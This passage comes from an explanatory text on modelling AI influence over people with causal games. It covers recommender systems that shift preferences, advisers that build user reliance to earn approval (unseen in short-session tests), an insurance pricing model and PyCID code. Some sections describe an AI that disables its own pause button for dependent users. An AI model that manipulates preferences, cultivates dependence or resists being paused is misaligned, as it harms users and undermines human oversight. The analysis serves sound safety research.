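| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but made the recommendations worthless by the users' initial preferences. The penalty reversed this loss of value and reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%. The penalised system's high sum is partly expected, because it was trained on that sum. The fall in the second and third columns for the unpenalised planner is more informative, because that system was not instructed to change users' preferences.

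In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate such a system on a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the learned model estimated the unpenalised planner's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised planners well above the unpenalised ones. A modeller could therefore trust it more for comparing policies than for estimating how much harm a policy does.

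Both standards are crude. People change their minds for good reasons, so a recommender that kept everyone at their initial preferences would be poor, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Random recommendations also influence users, and in the simulation they shifted preferences in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

### Removing the incentive to act through preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. People's preferences are a leading example. Their method trains the AI to ignore any benefit it gets by changing the delicate part, so they don't have to say which preferences are good.

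Let a be the action the AI is considering, ā a default action, and Z the person's preferences. The AI maximises

U(a, with Z as it would have been under ā)

The same quantity appeared in the test for an instrumental control incentive. In the shopping example, a means running the feed and ā means leaving the person alone. The AI calculates its commission as if the felt loss were still 1. A person with that loss would not buy, so in this calculation running the feed earns nothing.

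In a small test of such an AI, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. The agent can take the long way for a reward of 1, or push the person into the river and take the short way for 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while one with the path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the second agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate state even though it has no reason to cause them. A sales AI with this objective would likewise sell freely to anyone whose tastes had changed for some other reason.

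Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, though, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change a delicate state makes a system safe only if that state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Preferences that shift toward whatever users see don't meet this condition.

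This limit is important for a measure of power because Dahl's measure doesn't depend on intentions. An AI with no incentive to change anyone's preferences can still have a power of 1 over their purchases. If the company runs the feed only to display its stock, and the feed lowers the felt loss anyway, sales rise from 0 to 1 as before.

The objective is also difficult to apply in practice. Over several steps, the AI's action changes the state of the world, which then affects the reward both directly and through the person's preferences. The objective includes the direct effect but treats the person's preferences as if the state had not changed. No experiment can put a real person in both conditions at once, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

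### Does the person see it coming?

A person who can foresee the change in their tastes may avoid it. Suppose the feed works gradually, and a person can watch up to three sessions, each of which gives them 0.5 in entertainment. The sessions lower their felt loss from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.45, then to 0.2. Afterwards they have five chances to buy a product without advice. They buy only if the loss is below 3/7 (about 0.43), so they buy only if they have watched all three sessions.

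An unaware person expects their tastes to stay the same. They watch all three sessions and then buy five times. By their original preferences, the total is 3 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.4 = −0.5.

A person who foresees the drift and can hold to a plan watches two sessions and stops, for a total of 1. They might do this by setting a limit on the app in advance.

If the person foresees the drift but cannot bind themselves, the modeller can draw each stage of their life as a separate agent, with its own decision and utility nodes, and solve the game from the end:

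1. After two sessions, the felt loss is 0.45 and a purchase is worth −0.015. One more session gives 0.5 − 5 × 0.015 = 0.425, so this self carries on.
2. After one session, the loss is 0.7 and a purchase is worth −0.19. This self knows that the next one will carry on, so continuing gives 2 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.19 = 0.05. It carries on too.
3. The original self knows all this. Starting gives −0.5, so it never opens the feed.

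| How the modeller treats the person | Sessions | Purchases | Total by original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the drift | 3 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Foresees it and can commit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Successive selves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with having no feed, the AI's power over sales is 1 in the first case and 0 in the others. In the last case, the original self gives up two harmless sessions because it cannot trust its successors to stop. But foresight doesn't always prevent the purchases. With only three chances to buy, the original self would get 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 from starting, and would accept the change in its tastes in exchange for the entertainment.

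These models have a long history in economics. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Robert Strotz wrote in 1955 that people who know they won't stick to their plans can either commit themselves or choose only plans they will carry out. Thomas Schelling later studied how people enforce rules on themselves, often with outside help. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could provide that help, since it can commit to a plan if the person can't switch it off. But an AI that the person can't switch off would have considerable power of its own.

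### What experiments have found

Recent experiments suggest that people do not fully foresee how using an AI will affect their later choices. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

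The gap of about 25 points measures the AI's influence relative to a human conversation. Its influence relative to no conversation may be much smaller. Before the chat, 69.6% of participants in one experiment and 63.2% in the other had already chosen the AI, so most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human and became more willing to talk to one again.

The shift may also be a change in beliefs. Participants rated the AI's emotional support higher after the chat than they had expected to, which is consistent with learning about an unfamiliar product. In the adviser example, people might buy more after seeing the feed because they had learned that bad products are less bad than they thought. To distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in wants, an experimenter could give the same facts to people who had not seen the feed. If their felt loss also fell, the feed would be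 working through beliefs.

A longer study by Shi and colleagues, run with OpenAI, is stronger evidence of changing preferences. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The survey asked about choosing an AI and choosing a human separately, so a rise for AI did not automatically produce a decline for humans. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it compares kinds of conversation and cannot show how preferences would have changed without AI.

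The chatbot's manner may matter too. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), flattering chatbots make dealing with people less rewarding over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted an AI's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with its users, and followed them for 20 daily sessions. Experiments like this can estimate how much each level of relationship-seeking changes people's preferences and whether the effect grows from one session to the next. A causal model with evolving preferences needs both estimates.

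### Whose preferences count

This analysis doesn't settle whether the shopping feed harms the person, who loses 0.4 per purchase judged by their old preferences and gains 0.16 judged by their new ones. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases for decades, though they usually discuss larger decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes deciding whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting.

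Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects several ways of making the problem disappear, including the idea that a person has one true utility function behind the changing ones. He treats the person as a group of past, present and future selves, whose collective utility is a weighted average of their individual utilities. A University of Bristol page on the project compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgements into one estimate of sea-level rise.

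If the new preferences have weight w and the old ones 1 − w, each purchase is worth

0.16w − 0.4(1 − w) = 0.56w − 0.4

This is positive if w is above 5/7, or about 0.71, so the result depends on how the weights are set. One natural way is to weight each self in proportion to how long it lasts. If the AI runs the feed on the first of ten visits, the new self has a weight of 0.9 and the average is +0.10 per purchase. If it waits until halfway, the weight is 0.5 and the average is −0.12. Under this weighting, an AI could make its influence count as beneficial by acting early.

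The average also assumes that the two selves' utilities are on the same scale, which purchase records cannot confirm. Multiplying all the new self's payoffs by three would not change a perfect reasoner's choices, but it would lower the threshold for w from 0.71 to 0.45.

Others doubt that any such calculation can work. Carroll and colleagues cite Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul, who question whether a person can have a rational basis for a decision that changes who they are, since the decision also replaces the standards they would use to judge it.

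Two simpler tests for influence by someone else don't use weights. L.A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves afterwards. The feed passes this test, as would any influence that makes people glad of it. Pettigrew proposed a stricter test, that people should approve both before and after. The feed fails because the earlier self rates each purchase at −0.4. Honest advice passes, since it scores 0.3 by both the earlier and later selves' standards. The stricter test also rules out Diana's trainer and anything else that people resist at first and value later, so it works better as a warning sign than as a definition of harm.

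A modeller can still report the AI's power over sales without deciding whether the person's original or changed preferences should count, since what the person bought is the same under both. The person's gain or loss may differ, so the modeller needs to report it separately for each set of preferences.

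## When the person comes to rely on the AI

A person can lose control to an AI even if their goals stay the same. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later they follow its directions turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. They still want to reach the same places, but they have lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

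### Reliance as a variable

In Oberman's model, the person acts as the AI advises with probability r_t, which is their reliance in round t. Otherwise they use their fallback, meaning the policy they follow without the advice. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

r_{t+1} = (1 − δ) r_t + η (1 − r_t)

Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the AI's latest message encourages reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The factor 1 − r_t slows the growth as reliance approaches 1. The table starts from no reliance and uses η = 0.1 in every round.

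| Round | Reliance if none fades | Reliance if 5% fades each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Long run | 1 | 0.67 |

In general, reliance settles at η/(η + δ). If the AI stops encouraging reliance and 5% of it fades each round, it takes about 14 rounds to halve.

Suppose the person's fallback in the adviser example is never to buy, and their reliance has reached 0.5. An AI that always says "buy" then makes a sale half the time. This rate is midway between those for a perfect reasoner who knows the AI's policy and a fully credulous person.

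### What the person can still secure

Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee, whatever the AI says. For a utility function u and a fixed level of reliance r, the guaranteed value is

W_u(r) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(π, σ, r)

where π is the person's fallback policy, σ is the AI's message policy and V_u is the person's expected total utility. There is one such guarantee for every utility function the person might have. A person has at least as much power in one situation as in another if every guarantee is at least as high. This often leaves two situations unranked. Someone wealthy but housebound can secure some things that someone poor but mobile cannot, and the reverse. To get a single number, Oberman uses the utility function the person had at the start.

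Oberman defines the AI's power as the largest shift it can cause from the course events would take without advice. The shift is measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two courses. The calculation covers states and actions over time, with less weight on later ones. Oberman presents this as Dahl's definition in mathematical form, where the fallback is what the person would "otherwise do". But Dahl measures power over a chosen outcome, whereas Oberman uses whichever event the AI can affect most.

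In the adviser example, always saying "buy" raises the chance of a sale from 0 to r, so the AI's power is r. The most harmful AI would say "buy" only for bad products. A person who always complied with this AI would lose 0.7 per product on average, so the person's guaranteed payoff is −0.7r.

| Reliance | AI's power | Person's guaranteed payoff | Person's payoff with an honest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
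| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.30 |

When the AI is honest, relying on it more makes the person better off but lowers their guarantee. Oberman justifies using the worst case with the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if they never do. The worst case also matters for a practical reason: the company could replace its honest AI tomorrow, and the person would still be reliant.

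Oberman proves that more reliance never raises any of the person's guarantees and never shrinks the range of outcomes the AI can bring about. The proof assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Without this assumption, more reliance can leave the AI worse off. For example, if an AI can only say "buy" but its goal is for the person not to buy, it does worse when the person relies on it more.

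### When building reliance pays

Suppose the AI's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give its most helpful answer, which doesn't build reliance, or send a message that builds reliance but earns c less immediate approval. The user rates the same answer α higher for each unit of reliance. The AI values each round at γ times the previous one, so γ measures its patience.

If reliance does not fade, the first reliance-building message adds αη to approval in every later round. That is worth αηγ/(1 − γ) today, which exceeds the cost c when

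γ > c / (αη + c)

With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5. At γ = 0.45 the AI never builds reliance. At γ = 0.55 it builds reliance for two rounds, raising it to 0.19, and then gives helpful answers in every later round.

The AI stops building reliance because each further message adds less. It stops when reliance reaches 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ), which is 1/3 at γ = 0.6, 8/9 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.99 at γ = 0.99. A very patient AI therefore stops only when it has almost complete control. If reliance fades, the AI must be slightly more patient for building it to be worthwhile, but it may then never stop. With η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, Oberman calculates that the AI keeps building reliance forever, and reliance settles at 2/3.

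The length of the relationship can matter as much as patience. Take η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, and suppose reliance returns to zero after each session. An AI that sends a reliance-building message in the first round gives up 0.1 immediately and gains 0.01 in approval in every later round of the session. The discounted later gains total 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is too little to make up for the 0.1, and 0.102 in a session of 16, which is enough.

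Sessions of 16 rounds do little harm, since the AI sends one such message and reliance reaches only 0.01. But if the sessions never ended, the same AI would build reliance for 64 rounds, raising it to 0.47. Developers who tested it only in short sessions would see no sign of this buildup.

### Checks, caps and resets

Oberman mainly argues against the idea that an AI is safe if it can only talk. Before launch, developers might check that users start with little reliance and that no message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes the second check automatically, because the AI affects behaviour only when the person complies. The AI can therefore keep raising reliance each round without failing that check.

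A cap that keeps reliance below a set level whatever the AI does works better. A firm could enforce a cap of 0.1 by withholding the AI's advice on a random 90% of decisions. With that cap, the guaranteed payoff in the adviser example never falls below −0.07 per product.

The protection is weaker when one bad decision has lasting effects. If utility lies between 0 and 1 in each round, Oberman proves that a cap of r limits the loss of guaranteed value to r/(1 − γ)², where γ is now the weight the person gives to later rounds. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 0.05, this allows a loss of 5 out of a possible 10. The limit is useful only if the cap is below 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

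A cap on reliance also does not reverse harm already done. Suppose a person can cash in a pension but never rebuild it, and an AI recommends cashing it in every month. If they follow each recommendation with probability 0.1, the cap on reliance, the chance that they still have the pension after 20 months is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The AI may still gain by building reliance up to the cap.

A reset returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If the sessions are short enough, the AI has no reason to build reliance, but how short they must be depends on how quickly its messages raise it. In the 15-round example, if each message raised reliance by 0.1 instead of 0.01, building reliance would be worthwhile for the AI even in sessions of three rounds. Resets would not restore the pension either. They may also be hard to carry out, because the person's habits remain after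 the AI's memory is erased. Resetting reliance might require a break long enough for it to fade.

### Half decision-maker, half variable

The person in Oberman's model is a decision-maker when they use their fallback, which they can choose to suit their goals. When they comply, they respond like a chance node. Their reliance also follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Someone with a reliance of 0.5 who learns that the AI always says "buy" still buys half the time.

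Oberman chose this as a worst case, which suits a guarantee but is a poor basis for predicting sales to attentive customers. In the reasoning experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, students who learned of the AI's earlier errors were much less likely to follow it into another. Estimates of r and η from an honest adviser's records could be wrong for a new adviser, for the reason Lucas gave.

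The model also leaves out people who use the advice to form a plan of their own. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Such a person can guarantee themselves at least as much as someone whose fallback ignores the advice. In the adviser example with a reliance of 0.5, they could do the opposite of the advice whenever they act on their own. They would then buy half the time after either message, so the AI's choice of message would make no difference. This guarantees them −0.2 per product instead of −0.35. Oberman has not established whether such a person's guarantee always falls as reliance grows.

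The person's fallback, doing the task without the AI, may get worse with disuse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that AI systems designed to give immediate help may undermine people's long-term abilities. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models skill and reliance together. It proves that AI help can improve performance at first but leave it worse in the long run than it would have been without AI. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can also lead to different long-run outcomes.

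Oberman keeps the fallback fixed and acknowledges this as a limitation. This limitation affects any measure that compares the AI with no AI. Suppose the person could originally inspect products with effort that reduced their payoff by 0.1, so that their fallback, like the independent test, was worth 0.2. Honest advice worth 0.3 then adds 0.1. If they forget how to inspect after a year of using the AI, their fallback is worth 0. To a modeller who measured the fallback only then, the same advice would appear to add 0.3, three times as much. Resetting the person's reliance would not restore the skill.

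### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power so that an AI can pursue human power as its objective without knowing or guessing what anybody currently wants. Their measure therefore covers a wide set of possible goals, each a set of states of the world that the person might want to reach. In all five training runs of a small simulation, a robot with this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way.

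Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure from axioms. Let C_g be the person's capability for goal g, meaning the probability that they would reach it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Their power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ, with ζ > 1

Several axioms together make power depend on a sum over goals. For example, relabelling the goals must not matter, raising any capability must raise power, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. Three more axioms determine the rest of the formula:

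- **Reliability.** Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The function applied to each capability must therefore curve upwards.
- **Delay.** Discounting every capability by the same factor must not change which of two situations gives more power. This makes the function a power of C_g.
- **Independence.** Power in two unrelated situations must add up, which requires the logarithm.

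Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

The two papers make different assumptions about how people choose. In the 2025 version, people act partly from habit and partly by logit choice. When they plan, they expect the worst action that the AI's commitments still allow, but their power is calculated from what the AI will actually do. For example, a person might have two buttons for asking an AI to do task A or task B. If the AI labels one button A and the other B and commits to doing the task shown, a fully rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power. If the AI responds to the buttons without having committed, both seem equally useless, so the person presses one at random. Whichever task they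 want, they get it half the time, which gives log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit. An AI with this objective therefore has a reason to make commitments.

The 2026 version accepts any model of what people do when they have a given goal. People can learn from the AI's past actions, but they do not best respond to its current policy, which they cannot observe, so here too the person is only partly a decision-maker. In the adviser example, the measure would treat a switch to the sales-driven AI as secret until the AI's actions revealed it.

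When Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power, they give extra weight to those who have least. At one natural setting, reducing one person from 1 bit of power to 0 outweighs any gain to one other person who also started with 1 bit.

### Where the measures disagree

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares this approach with an older measure called empowerment. Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, as the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can transmit to future states of the world.

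Consider a driver who wants to reach one of two destinations. They type it into a navigation app and follow every instruction.

| Situation | Heitzig and Potham's power | Guaranteed chance of arriving | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app, and the driver knows both routes | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |
| Reliable app | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| App that secretly swaps the destinations | −∞ | 0 | 1 bit |

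Oberman's guarantee falls to zero as soon as the driver depends on the app, even if the app is reliable. Heitzig and Potham's power falls only when the driver would actually fail to arrive. This measure has no lower limit here because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The 2026 paper avoids this by requiring that the person's current state always count as one goal already attained. Empowerment stays at 1 bit throughout because what the driver types still determines where they end up.

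Empowerment can also rise for reasons the driver doesn't care about. For example, a dashboard with a choice of 1,024 wallpapers would provide 10 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared measures in simulated random environments that excluded both wrongly wired controls and irrelevant influence. They found that the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

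The guarantee doesn't measure how well the driver with the reliable app is doing, and Heitzig and Potham's power doesn't measure how much the driver depends on the app, so neither is enough alone. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming a small chance in each step that the AI stops working or turns against people. If the app failed on one trip in ten, a driver who could not navigate alone would have log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits of power, while one who could navigate alone would keep the full 1 bit.

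The measures can also change differently when options are added. Oberman's guarantee assumes the best possible fallback policy, so adding options never lowers it. Heitzig and Potham's power measure can fall, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. For a logit chooser with sensitivity 1, it is about 0.1 bits with two options and −3.8 bits with 100.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also depends heavily on the list of goals. If a modeller splits "reach the shop" into "reach the north door" and "reach the south door", the driver seems to gain power although nothing on the road has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and propose taking the goals from the states in the model, but the modeller still decides how finely to divide those states. Oberman avoids counting goals, but must then either leave many situations unranked or rely on a single utility function.

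Reliance also affects the behavior of an AI that pursues Heitzig and Potham's objective. In one of their examples, the AI can enable or disable its own pause button. The button gives the person an extra choice, but pausing the AI removes its help. For a person who has 100 bits of power with the AI and 90 without it, the AI leaves the button enabled only if the chance of a pause in each step is below about 1 in 11. This threshold falls as the person depends more on the AI, so an AI built to preserve human power may prevent the users who depend on it most from pausing it.

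## A full application: pricing algorithms and insurance customers

Someone who renews their home insurance every year without comparing prices is like the driver who has stopped checking the assistant's directions. UK insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then charge them more at each renewal. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed that renewing customers should pay no more than new ones buying through the same sales channel. Hammond and colleagues used a causal game to predict the effects of such a rule, taking most of their numbers from market data for 2013–18.

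### The model

The game has three agents: two firms, which set prices by algorithm, and a customer. Hammond and colleagues assume that 60% of customers are currently with firm one and 40% with firm two. The other inputs are:

- A policy costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer.
- Switching costs a "savvy" customer £38 in time and effort, and 72% of customers are savvy.
- The other 28% are "inert". They never switch, whatever the price, but they can go without insurance.

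Each algorithm's input includes which firm the customer is with, but not whether the customer is savvy. The firms quote their prices at the same time. The customer then renews, switches or leaves the market.

Competition pushes the price for new customers down to cost, £206. Switching therefore costs a savvy customer 206 + 38 = £244, and each firm charges its existing customers the same amount. A firm could instead charge £296 and keep only its inert customers, but it would earn 0.28 × 90 = £25.20 per existing customer instead of £38. Every customer gains 296 − 244 = £52.

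### The predicted effects of the ban

Hammond and colleagues model the ban as a pre-policy intervention because the firms know about it before they set their algorithms. The ban limits each algorithm to rules that ignore the customer's current firm, which removes the arrow from that firm to the price. A second intervention also reduces the switching cost to zero. The table gives the published results.

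| | No ban | Ban | Ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 at firm one, £250 at firm two | £224 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244 | £288 at firm one, £250 at firm two | £224 |
| Customers who switch, on average | 36% | 21.6% | Not given |
| Average customer's gain | £52 | £23.20 | £72 |

The £23.20 figure is 0.6 × (296 − 288) + 0.4 × (296 − 250). The paper gives £23.12, perhaps because of rounding.

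The FCA had expected the ban to reduce switching, raise prices for switchers, lower prices for renewing customers and leave customers better off overall. In the model, the ban alone produces only the first two effects. Hammond and colleagues explain that firms do better by keeping prices high than by competing for each other's customers, because so many customers are inert and the switching cost is so high.

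### Checking the equilibrium

The prices of £288 and £250 are not an equilibrium. They leave firm one's savvy customers indifferent between staying and switching. If these customers switch, firm one should cut its price to £287, which would raise its profit from £13.80 to £48.60 per customer in the market. If they stay, firm two's low price attracts nobody, so firm two should charge £295 instead, which would raise its profit from £17.60 to £35.60.

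No other pair of fixed prices is stable either. If savvy customers are leaving the more expensive firm, it gains by cutting its price. If nobody is switching, the cheaper firm gains by raising its price, until both charge about £296. Firm two then gains by undercutting firm one. The firms therefore have to randomise their prices.

We can still work out how customers fare. Eliminating unprofitable prices one round at a time shows that firm one never charges less than £261 and firm two never less than £249. Firm one can then charge £286, and firm two £295, without losing customers. These prices guarantee them profits of 0.6 × £80 = £48 and 0.4 × £89 = £35.60 per customer in the market. A policy is worth £90 more than it costs to supply, so at most £6.40 is left for the average customer. In this model, the ban is worse for customers than the published figure suggests.

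Before the ban, nobody switches in the only stable case, because a firm losing savvy customers at £244 would cut its price to £243. After the ban, the random prices sometimes differ by more than £38, so some customers switch. At most 17% do, because each switch costs £38 and only £6.40 per customer is available.

The £224 price is also unstable, because either firm would gain by charging £223. If switching becomes free for everyone, the firms undercut each other almost to cost and customers gain about £90. If inert customers still never switch, the firms randomise their prices and customers gain about £61 on average. Both gains are above £52, so Hammond and colleagues' ranking of the three policies still holds, but their effect sizes do not.

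### Where the modelling choices enter

Inert customers are close to fixed responders, and a chance node fixed at "renew" would predict their behaviour perfectly at prices up to £296. Savvy customers need a decision node. Nobody switches at £244, so a modeller who fitted one chance node to all the renewals at that price would conclude that a firm could charge everyone £296 and earn £90 from each. The firm would instead lose the savvy customers and earn an average of £25.20 across all its original customers.

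Raising the price from £244 to £296 would cut the probability of renewal from 1 to 0 for savvy customers and leave it at 1 for inert ones. By Dahl's measure, the price rise has no power over whether inert customers renew, even though each of them pays £52 more.

The outcome also depends on what the algorithm can observe. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI that sets prices from customers' details might exploit customers more. A modeller can represent this by adding an arrow from the customer's type to the price. Without a ban, each firm would then charge its inert customers £296 and its savvy ones £244. The average customer's gain would fall from £52 to 0.72 × 52 = £37.44, and inert customers would bear the whole loss. Without this arrow, the savvy customers protect the inert ones, because the firm cannot tell them apart. But if more than 38/90, or 42%, of customers were inert, a firm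 would earn more by charging £296 and losing the savvy ones.

The published fall in switching depends on how the modeller weights the equilibria. Hammond and colleagues list four outcomes before the ban, with 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switching, and two after it, with 0% or 43.2%. Equal weights give an average of 36% before the ban and 21.6% after it. Even if all six outcomes were stable, other weights could give any change from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2.

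### What happened after the real ban

The FCA's rule took effect on 1 January 2022. It caps the renewal price at the price for an equivalent new customer, whereas the model sets the two equal. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, examined the results for the FCA using data on millions of policies. The table shows their averages for home insurance, unadjusted for inflation. Attrition, the share of policies not renewed with the same firm, is a proxy for switching.

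| Home insurance | 2019–21 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Price for existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Gap | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Expected claims per policy | £92.26 | £137.51 |
| Attrition | 26% (2020) | 25% (2022) |

The model correctly predicted that new customers would pay more. Its published prices for them rise by £44, from £206 to firm two's £250, which is close to the actual rise of £46. But expected claims rose by £45 over the same period, so the match may be a coincidence. The model was wrong about renewing customers, whose prices stayed flat while claims became more expensive. Average home insurance prices also fell by 7% to 12%, depending on the type of policy, in the first quarter of the new rule.

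Attrition barely changed overall, but it rose among newer customers and fell among long-standing ones. Chan and colleagues attribute the rise to easier switching and the fall to fairer renewal prices. Attrition also includes people who gave up their insurance altogether.

Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the reforms on average home insurance prices. For motor insurance, they estimated a fall of £6.63 per policy, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59. The rule covered every insurer, which left no unaffected group, so they compared groups of policies whose prices had risen steeply at each renewal before the ban to groups whose prices had not. If firms also respond to their rivals' new prices, as they do in the game, this method can miss changes that all of them share.

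The real reforms were also broader than the ban in the model. On the same day, firms had to make it easier to cancel automatic renewal, so the package was closer to the second intervention, which the model predicted would help customers. The home insurance market had many more than two firms, and the ten largest held about 80% of it.

Real firms also have more possible moves than the game includes, and a game can't predict moves that the modeller left out. Chan and colleagues describe two ways an insurer might get around the rule. It could launch a succession of brands, each cheap at first and more expensive once it has enough customers, or it could sell a new basic policy cheaply while existing customers stay on a more expensive version. The number of basic car insurance policies on one comparison site almost tripled after the reforms, although rising living costs may also explain this.

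### Computing larger games

A modeller can solve small games with PyCID, a free library for the programming language Python. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, describe how it finds optimal policies, Nash equilibria, incentives and the effects of interventions. The adviser example looks like this:

```python
import pycid

game = pycid.MACID(
    [("Quality", "Message"), ("Message", "Purchase"),
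     ("Quality", "Payoff"), ("Purchase", "Payoff"),
     ("Purchase", "Commission")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["Message"], 2: ["Purchase"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["Commission"], 2: ["Payoff"]},
)
game.add_cpds(
    Quality=pycid.bernoulli(0.3),
    Message=[0, 1],
    Purchase=[0, 1],
    Payoff=lambda Quality, Purchase: Purchase * (2 * Quality - 1),
    Commission=lambda Purchase: Purchase,
)
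game.get_ne(solver="enumpure")
```

Agent 1 is the AI and agent 2 is the person. The last line finds every equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. There are two: the AI always says "buy" or always says "don't", and in both the person never buys.

According to its documentation, the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* library also finds equilibria in which agents randomise. It uses another library, pygambit, to find them for any number of players, according to *Recent Releases of pycid* on the software index Ecosyste.ms. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded that PyCID's code had last changed in September 2023, so a modeller may have to install older versions of the packages it depends on.

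The number of possible decision rules grows very quickly. Suppose the insurance firms can charge any whole number of pounds from 206 to 296, which is 91 prices. The customer could face 91 × 91 pairs of prices, be with either firm, and be of either type, which makes 33,124 situations. With three options in each, there are 3^33,124 deterministic rules, a number with more than 15,000 digits, so no computer can list them all. But the customer sees both prices before choosing, so the modeller can work out the best choice in each situation separately and then solve the firms' pricing game.

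Hammond and colleagues measured how much this kind of splitting helps. In their test games, pairs of agents play matching pennies (one wins if two coins match, the other if they differ), and one extra agent depends on everyone. With nine agents, solving the diagram piece by piece was about 1,000 times faster than solving the equivalent game tree. Where a game has no separate parts, they expect both methods to take about the same time.

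*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) explains that the time to compute probabilities can grow exponentially with the diagram's treewidth, which measures how far it is from a simple branching tree. Memory is a particular problem for models of long conversations. A person who remembers 30 yes-or-no messages could have any of about a billion (2^30) histories, and a decision rule needs an entry for each. The modeller can replace the full history with a summary, such as the person's current trust in the AI, but then has to show that the summary keeps whatever affects the person's choices.

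A small game can also have many solutions. Vonk and colleagues find eight Nash equilibria in a two-agent version of their deterrence game, so a solver that stops at the first equilibrium it finds can give a misleading answer.

### A checklist for claims about an AI's power

The questions below apply to any claimed measurement of an AI's power over people, such as a company's statement that its shopping assistant raises sales by 20%. Without answers to the first two, the figure has no definite meaning. Weak answers to the others are reasons to report a wider range or collect more evidence. The right-hand column applies each question to the insurance model's predictions about the ban.

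| Question | Answer for the insurance model |
|---|---|
| What is the outcome, and what is the alternative? | Prices, switching and customers' gains, with and without the ban |
| Who knows about the change, and when? | The firms know before setting their algorithms, and customers see both prices before choosing |
| Has anyone tested how people respond? | No; the 72% is the share who said they actively searched for new policies |
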